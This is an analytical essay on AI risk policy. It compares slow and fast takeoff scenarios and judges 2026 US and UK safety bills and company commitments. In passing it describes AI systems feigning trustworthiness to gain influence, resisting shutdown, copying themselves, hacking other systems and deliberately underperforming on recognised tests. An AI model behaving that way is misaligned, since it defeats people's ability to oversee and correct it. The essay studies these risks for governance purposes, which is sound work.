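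The economics writer Noah Smith also suspects that people are arguing about the wrong thing. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he observes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. The sceptics he cites argue, for example, that new ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. If they are right, P(F) is low, but we still don't know how dangerous AI would be if it improved slowly.

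### Direction without speed

Two days later, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) split the superintelligence camp's view into claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale.

Williams, a philosopher, is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible scepticism, and he counts Narayanan among its proponents. But he thinks their arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than the camp expects. In their strongest arguments, the sceptics don't dispute the direction, which he considers hugely important. He adds that none of the arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the camp might be right about speed too.

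Narayanan and Kapoor accept the direction in which AI's capabilities are heading, but not that people are on course to lose control. The phrase "directionally correct" also understates how much scale matters. A company that automates half its research is moving in the same direction as one that automates all of it, but only the second has removed people from the process. Anyone arguing that slow progress could end in catastrophe has to explain how people would lose control despite having decades to react.

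### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano gave one of the best-known explanations in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. He described two alternatives to the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise. He thought that picture was probably wrong.

One scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", begins with the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what they want. As AI improves, companies and public agencies get much better at hitting their targets. Police forces create a false sense of security, and companies make their profits by manipulating customers and officials. For a while people can notice such problems and choose better targets. Eventually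 the system becomes too complex for anyone to correct without more AI, which has measurable targets of its own. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a time.

The other failure, called "going out with a bang", involves AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps the systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence has a good reason to perform well. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. These systems do useful work until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack causes a few to fail, those failures cause others, and people lose control.

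Christiano's whimper needs AI to improve at hitting targets faster than people improve at choosing them, which could happen over decades. His bang ends quickly because automated systems depend on one another, and it doesn't require a jump in capability. Both scenarios also need AI to be widely used. Christiano said faster progress makes wide use less likely, in which case the same problems would arise inside a laboratory. In both scenarios, the diffusion of AI leads to catastrophe, so slow diffusion would delay it.

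Christiano's idea of slow progress is much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's. He wrote that he was scared "even if we have several years", which doesn't show that the danger would remain after 40 years of repeated correction. He also thought fast progress would make both problems worse, and that is now his main concern. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

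In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, Christiano gave three reasons people might be unable to reverse course. He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees, about 12 for every person alive. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, the AI system could stop them from shutting it down, and most of the "people" doing anything in the world, who would mostly be AIs, would want it to continue. The first obstacle could arise even with perfectly obedient AI, but the other two require AI with goals of its own, so they depend on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right that developers can detect deception and limit what AI systems may do.

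### Damage that accumulates

Some slow catastrophes don't require AI to have any goals. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis, in which superintelligence causes abrupt, large-scale events that lead to human extinction or permanently reduce humanity's potential. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

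Her example is a "perfect storm" in 2040, when fake evidence has made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories develop deadlier pathogens, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable alone, but each makes the others harder to manage. For instance, people who trust no source of information are harder to organise against an epidemic.

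The hypothesis doesn't require a fast takeoff, and people cause much of the harm themselves. It does require damage to accumulate faster than society can repair it. If AI does 5 points of damage a year and society repairs 20% of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at 25 points. If society repairs only 5% a year, the total climbs towards 100. A pace of AI progress that is harmless in one country could therefore ruin another that repairs damage more slowly.

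Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong answer to this kind of catastrophe, because resilience largely means repairing damage faster. The weakest step in the hypothesis is the claim that society couldn't recover. Germany and Japan rebuilt after a war that destroyed much of their industry. A collapse caused by AI could kill an enormous number of people, but it would be permanent only if something stopped the survivors from rebuilding.

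### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason why a loss of control might be permanent. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without people. About 60% of American output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a destructive ideology has to leave enough believers alive to spread it. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

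AI that could replace people in nearly all these roles would remove the dependence. The closest existing example is a state funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

Ordinary competition could be enough to bring this about. A company that insists on human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human officials and soldiers worries about falling behind its rivals. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and obey labour laws when they hire people, but face few equivalent requirements when they use AI. Workers also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers even more reliant on AI.

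In this account, people as a group could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so solving misalignment wouldn't prevent the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to survive because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

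A calculation shows how gradual this could be. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which 95 depends on human work and grows by 2% a year. The other 5 comes from businesses that need no people, and grows by 15% a year. Those businesses produce about 15% of output after 10 years, 37% after 20 years and 66% after 30 years. Total output has grown fivefold by then but has never doubled within four years, so even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense has not happened. The part that depends on human work is 81% larger than at the start, and most people might think they were doing well.

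Wages could be misleading too. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Radiologists' rising pay is therefore compatible with either view of the future.

Fast progress would make disempowerment harder to prevent, because regulators would have less time to respond and AI could spread harmful ideas before people learned to resist them. But the central mechanism only requires AI to become better and cheaper than people at almost every job. Such AI would be close to what the two camps called strong AGI, but it wouldn't have to arrive soon. If it came in 2075, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the next half century could be correct and disempowerment could still follow. They have said that the eventual result of a slow path to strong AGI is too distant to plan for.

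### Whether institutions can correct the drift

Narayanan and Kapoor regard gradual harms as serious but unlikely to be existential, because they expect institutions to have time to correct them. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of its own automation, Narayanan predicts that companies will hand AI any job they understand well enough to specify, and that people will do the hard-to-define work in between. He considers this human bottleneck a good thing, and argues that people don't have to check every task as long as they can oversee the whole process at enough points. He accepts that "full RSI", in which AI research becomes a closed loop without people, could upset this arrangement, and would rather regulate that loop than limit computing power.

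If AI can't do the work in between, this directly answers *Gradual Disempowerment*, because companies and governments would still need people, who would therefore still have bargaining power. If AI can do it, people will stay involved only where somebody chooses to accept the delay, and competition will discourage that choice. A closed loop could then develop outside AI laboratories, in a bank or a ministry for example, and Narayanan would seem to have the same reason to support regulating it there.

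The history of chess suggests that people may be slow to notice when their contribution stops mattering. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games between teams of people and computers. According to *ai is not normal technology*, the human partner became useless around 2013, but Kasparov was still arguing in 2017 that such teams could beat the strongest computer playing alone. If a human supervisor in a bank became equally useless, the bank's procedures might look the same.

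Institutions corrected many of the worst abuses of the Industrial Revolution, Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for AI's social harms. Workers could press for these changes by going on strike, because factory owners needed their labour. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. AI might remove this pressure by making human labour less necessary.

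They also argue that using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. This protects their income but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. If the government regulates AI propaganda instead, it gains power over what citizens may say. Companies can also spend their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

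This shows how correction could fail, not that it will. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most powerful voting groups in many democracies. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. These examples suggest that political rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. They are less informative about a society where almost nobody's work is needed, because Norway's government still relies on Norwegian officials and soldiers, and most pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day.

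Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit's group, who ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that those who resist will eventually lose out to those who don't. Christiano similarly expected popular movements for reform, as well as countries that "put on the brakes" and then fell behind. Still, all of them discuss opposition in only a few sentences, although it could determine the outcome.

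In Jedlička's alternative, which he calls a social singularity, people's expectations about AI could cause sudden upheaval before the technology does, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The upheaval might stop a dangerous trend or start a violent conflict. Society could therefore change suddenly even if AI progresses gradually.

Time helps institutions only if they act while they still have influence. In the calculation above, 85% of the economy still depends on human work in year 10, which gives people leverage, but only about a third does by year 30. Yet there may be no obvious moment to act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. Institutions that wait for a warning could therefore act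 too late, unless someone decides in advance which measurements count as one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

### Slow, but unlike earlier changes

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people have worried about machines replacing them for two centuries, and that new kinds of work have always appeared. *ai is not normal technology* accepts much of their account of diffusion, and says they are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, because a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks reflects how those institutions work, and is weak evidence about the technology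 itself.

The proposed difference, that earlier technologies complemented human thought whereas AI imitates it, isn't quite true of every earlier technology, since calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living. Kulveit and colleagues make the more careful point that someone still had to decide what to calculate and what the answer meant, which AI can increasingly do too. When machines took over one kind of work in the past, people moved to another, but they can't do that if the machine can also learn the new job.

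AI's differences from earlier technologies don't make it catastrophic. People might enjoy a world in which they no longer had to work, provided they kept enough political power to protect their share of it. But the differences do weaken the comparison with electricity. Electrification is a good guide to how long factories take to reorganise, but electricity could not take over managing them, as AI might. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence is therefore much stronger on the pace of change than on who will be in charge afterwards.

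According to the same critique, biological weapons are the most concrete catastrophic risk. AI could contribute without acting on its own, just by reducing the skill a person needs to design and make a pathogen. It could reach that level of capability slowly, even though an engineered pandemic would spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, restricting dangerous materials and equipment, doesn't depend on how fast AI improves either.

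Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other dangers, such as a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and warns that rapid progress would leave little time to deal with them. Slower progress would give governments longer to prevent such a takeover, but soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, would still become easier to replace.

Several slow catastrophes could happen without a fast takeoff, but only if people hand over important decisions to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that people will stay in control. Critics could therefore still say that they dismiss the danger by assumption, though the faulty assumption would be about control instead of speed. The superintelligence camp has paid less attention to this possibility. In its reply, the AI Futures Project disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, and the ability of institutions to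 correct slow harms was not among them.

| Feared outcome | Needs a fast takeoff? | Needs AI that acts on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes power from inside a laboratory before outsiders can react | Yes, or years of secrecy | Yes |
| Influence-seeking systems fail together and people lose control (Christiano's "bang") | No | Yes |
| Measurable targets gradually replace what people want (Christiano's "whimper") | No | Partly, since people delegate more and more decisions |
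| People lose influence over the economy and the state | No | Yes, but obedient systems are enough |
| A small group uses AI to seize a country | No, though a large lead would help | Probably, to replace soldiers and officials |
| Accumulated damage ends in collapse | No | No |
| Someone uses AI to make a biological weapon | No | No |

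## 2026: laws and proposals judged in both futures

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to plan for gradual progress and be ready to change course, which works only if there is time to change course. A government has to notice the danger, decide what to do and put the decision into effect before the harm becomes irreversible. If these steps take times N, D and I, and W is the time between the first clear warning and irreversible harm, the plan needs

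N + D + I < W

W may be decades if AI progresses gradually, which is long enough for even a slow government to meet this condition, but only months in a fast takeoff. A government that waits for a clear warning therefore assumes that W is long. This makes its timetable depend on gradual progress, although a robust policy was supposed to work without that assumption.

### Eighteen months to start

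Two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives have drafted the SAFE AI Act, which would set safety requirements for the most advanced AI. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, the text of a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it above two rival bills but points out that most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

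The AI Futures Project's November forecasts suggest that a takeoff might last about ten months. Its full model's median for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, and in the middle of its writers' range, AI had even odds of surpassing top experts at nearly everything by the end of that year. The gap between two medians is only a loose guide to the length of a takeoff, and other forecasters expect a longer one or none.

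Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. If the sponsors then introduced their bill at once and it became law on 1 March, which would be extraordinarily quick, most of it would take effect on 1 September 2028. A takeoff that began in February 2027 and lasted ten months would end nine months before then. For the rules to be in force by December 2027, Congress would have had to pass the Act in June 2026, six months before anyone published its text.

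If the takeoff began three years later, the same Act would already have been in force for 17 months. So the length of W matters much less for a law that Congress passes before the warning, because the 18 months run while nothing is happening.

Events in 2026 suggest how long governments take when they react to a warning instead. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response. The White House obtained voluntary promises from AI companies at the end of that month, and the first deadlines fall on 31 December. Even these promises, which needed no vote, will have taken about half a year to produce auditors. Binding rules would take about two years on the optimistic timetable above.

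A slow response also changes which policy is best. In the decision table, shared measures have a loss of 70 rather than 100 in the fast future only because the table assumes their trigger works in time. If the response is in time with probability q and achieves nothing otherwise, the expected loss in that future is 100 − 30q. When q is 75%, shared measures are the best policy if the chance of a fast future is between about 8% and 14%. That range shrinks to a single point when q is 50%, and below 50% shared measures are never best. If an official thinks W is equally likely to be 6, 12, 24 or 48 months, and the government needs 18 months to respond, q is 50%.

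### Deciding before the warning

A government can cut D to almost nothing, and shorten I, by deciding its response in advance. It can make a conditional commitment, under which stricter measures apply as soon as somebody observes a stated capability. For example, a law might require companies to keep people in charge of AI research once AI can plan and run a long series of experiments without help.

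Two people who disagree about the future can both accept such a rule, because they disagree about whether it will ever apply. Suppose the stricter measures would cost 8 units. A sceptic who sees a 5% chance that anything will trigger them expects a cost of 0.4, compared with 8 if they applied now. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects a cost of 4.8 and may think that well worth it.

In the summer, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government, in an open letter, to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given place. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, because a government that paces AI can also let development go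 faster when security and resilience are good enough. He complains that nobody knows how to put the idea into practice, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

Much of the difficulty lies in setting a trigger that outsiders can check, as METR's study of Anthropic shows. A law that took effect at a twofold speed-up would not apply at METR's central estimate of 1.9, but it would if officials used the top of the confidence interval. It would have to specify who measures the speed-up, by what method, and whether the law applies when the confidence interval includes the threshold.

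Companies are poor judges of whether their own triggers have been met. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, was more reassuring than the private one. A company can also train its models for the test, and a deceptive system that recognised a test might do badly on purpose.

A trigger may also go off too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a popular proposal in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it can't. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Checks on deployment would also miss the theft of a company's research methods, which could happen before the company had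 built any dangerous model.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement without a principled method while companies pressed them to approve, and they might end up endorsing business as usual. This is a strong objection to using safety arguments as the only trigger. A trigger based on how much research AI does by itself would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would have to measure that amount rather than prove that a model is safe.

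An earlier trigger will cause more false alarms. Suppose an early trigger catches 90% of fast takeoffs in time but also goes off in 30% of normal futures, while a late one catches 40% and goes off in 5%. If the stricter measures prevent 60 units of harm in a fast future and cause 8 in a normal one, the early trigger prevents 30 more units on average in a fast future and causes 2 more in a normal one. It is the better choice if the chance of a fast future is above 6.25%. People who avoided arguing about that probability when they agreed to a conditional commitment will have to argue about it when they choose the trigger.

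### The measures on the table

None of the American bills in this table is law, and only the White House Accord and Anthropic's waiting period are under way.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect in the two futures |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord: audits and internal controls | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | Helps in both, but only as a source of warning |
| Manchester Compact: international principles | British proposal for 2027 | Could help in both, but may come too late for a fast takeoff |
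| Revised FRONTIER Act: disclosure and outside verifiers | Proposed in the House | Helps in both |
| Anthropic's draft bill: power to block a model that poses an imminent risk | Anthropic is rewriting part of it | Costs little if AI is normal, helps little in a fast takeoff |
| MONITOR Act: approval before release | Proposed in the Senate | Costs most if AI is normal |
| SAFE AI Act: government tests, standards and limits on speed | Discussion draft | Helps most in a fast takeoff, if it is in force by then |
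| Waiting period before a new model works on the next one | Anthropic has adopted 14 days and proposes a longer legal minimum | Helps almost only in a fast takeoff |

### Watching the companies

President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including today's. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to try to stop their AI from hacking into other systems, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported agents doing so. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord also calls for internal monitoring and oversight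 by company boards.

The promises require each company to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. Reuters reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

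Auditors are useful in either future. If AI is normal, they may catch defective products, and if a takeoff begins, they may be the first outsiders to see it, which would shorten N. But the accord gives nobody the power to stop a company that ignores its auditors. The companies may also have trouble finding good auditors in four weeks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a private market for such checks does not exist yet and will take time to develop, so the government should do the checking at first.

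Britain's proposal would also impose little burden in a normal future. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law. That order makes sense if W is long. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, however, countries might still be negotiating the principles when the takeoff ends, and each would then have to write its own law.

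The FRONTIER Act would make disclosure compulsory in the United States. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the July version, calls it "still a visibility bill at heart". In that version, any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The very largest would have to keep a licensed outside verifier permanently and give it access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

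These duties fall on companies that can easily afford them, so they would burden society little if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Permanent access to records would also give outsiders a much better view of a company's internal research than its published reports do. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for transparency, but the September coalition wrote to the Senate because it thought transparency without binding standards would not be enough.

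### What "imminent" assumes

Most of the proposals would let the government stop a model in an emergency, but they differ in how much proof the government would need. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

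Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that officials would have to prove the imminent risk to a court. Anthropic called the wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

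Waiting until a danger is imminent is reasonable if officials can still stop it then. If the danger is that customers will misuse a finished but unreleased model, an order not to release it may be enough. But a system that does AI research inside the company is already in use. By the time anyone could prove that it was about to escape control, it might have copied itself elsewhere or helped design a successor with the same fault. The threshold therefore works only if officials get ample warning, and they may get the least warning about systems used this way.

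The threshold is also far higher than a comparison of costs would suggest. If delaying a model costs $50 million and would prevent an attack costing $10 billion, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of the attack is above 0.5%. Few judges would call an attack with a one-in-200 chance imminent. But in a normal future, the threshold protects companies from officials who block products on weak evidence or for political reasons.

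Other proposals use the same language as Anthropic's draft. July's FRONTIER Act gave verifiers 72 hours to refer an "imminent catastrophic risk" to the Commerce Secretary. The think tank FAI explains that the Secretary could then suspend the model's development as well as its deployment. Power over development makes a large difference because it covers systems that the company never meant to sell. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as one for "serious and immediate" dangers.

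The SAFE AI Act would create that power almost immediately, well before most of its other measures took effect. If setting up the government's own evaluators were one of the measures that took 18 months, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but might not learn in time that there was a reason to. The auditors that companies hire under the accord could warn the government in the meantime, if they were free to share what they found.

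### Licences and speed limits

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model before its release, not only in emergencies. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. If AI is a normal technology, the act would be the most burdensome of these measures, since companies would have to wait for permission even when nothing was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this kind of licensing. The act would also do little about the danger the superintelligence camp fears most if a company could keep using an unapproved model for its own research.

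The SAFE AI Act addresses that danger more directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

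Tests and standards impose a burden in every future, but a limit on growth imposes almost none while progress stays below it. If the centre capped progress at three times the pace of 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic would not have to change anything yet, on METR's estimate. A cap of 1.5 times that pace would already require it to slow down. A government that expects AI to be normal can therefore accept a high cap without giving up much, though it would still have to decide how to measure growth.

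Anthropic has begun to try a simpler limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and argued for slowing down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out five principles for legislation. They include risk assessments, testing, auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

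A fixed wait has the unusual advantage of becoming stricter as progress speeds up, without anyone having to notice a warning or decide anything. If each new model takes 180 days, a 60-day wait makes a round of improvement a third longer, and a 14-day wait makes it only 8% longer. If AI sped up research until a new model took ten days, the company could complete about 36 rounds a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait and 5 with a 60-day wait. A fixed wait would also limit how many redesigns Good's imagined machine could complete in two years, even though each redesign took half as long as the one before.

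Companies might get around the wait, however. The old model could keep improving the company's methods in the meantime, or the company could describe a much better model as a minor update. A single round might also produce a very large improvement. So the wait is a good way to slow a loop made of many short steps, but somebody outside the company would have to decide what counts as a new model and check when it started work.

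### RAND's attempt to plan across the disagreement

RAND, which published Lempert and colleagues' work on deep uncertainty, has also tried to find a plan that suits both camps. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) aim to turn a polarised argument into work on specific strategies. They argue that humanity can realise AI's benefits only if people have an environment in which they can live alongside AI and still have real influence over what happens. They say countries also need security arrangements that keep relations among competitors stable enough for anyone to build that environment.

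This approach avoids the question of how fast AI will improve, since people could lose influence in a slow or fast transition. It also includes military competition, which Narayanan and Kapoor left out of their essay, and gives a reason why neither good domestic institutions nor stability between countries is enough by itself. A country with excellent courts and regulators may abandon them if it thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and stability between countries would not stop companies and ministries from gradually handing their decisions to AI.

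But even if everyone agrees on what people need, a government still has to work out how soon they need it. Security arrangements between rivals usually take years to negotiate. If W is ten months, a government could accept both requirements and still fail to meet either, so it would need a temporary measure to gain time. The superintelligence camp and its critics disagree about how drastic that measure should be.

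### Too weak for a fast takeoff, or too strong for a slow one

The AI Futures Project thinks measures that both camps can accept are too weak for the worst case. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. The US lead over China is much shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

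If Lifland is right about how long alignment will take, audits and a 14-day wait are clearly inadequate. But they could still reveal that a takeoff had begun, and inspectors who had already worked inside companies would make a pause easier to enforce. The objection is therefore a better reason to do more than to reject the modest measures. It would justify rejecting them if they persuaded the public that the problem was under control, as Westover fears safety cases might.

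A pause could also fail to produce an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt and later resume from a worse position. Lifland and colleagues answer in their August proposals that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That would reduce the harm from a failed pause but probably wouldn't eliminate it, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

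The opposite objection is that strong measures may concentrate power because of a premise that proves false. A government that licenses models decides which companies may sell them, and it may keep that power long after people stop expecting a takeoff. Some of the people it would regulate are also political donors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation is a good reason to be wary of letting one official approve or block individual models, though it doesn't show that the money affected any decision about AI.

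In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, so a slowdown would not impose the beliefs of a tiny group. But Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects people who can reasonably reject a restriction, even if they are in the minority.

All three bills offer some protection against concentrated power because they would leave stronger state laws in place. Those laws keep any single federal official from having the last word on safety, though they don't prevent that official from blocking a model unfairly. By contrast, the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June would copy several state laws and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

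An expiry date would limit the waste if the danger never comes. A licensing system that costs society 2 units a year would waste 6 if it lapsed after three years, but 40 if nobody got round to repealing it for 20 years. However, the danger might come in the fourth year, after the inspectors had found other jobs. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the power to refuse licences lapse while keeping the inspectors and the disclosure rules. It would then have to restore only that power, because the people who know how to use it would still be in place.
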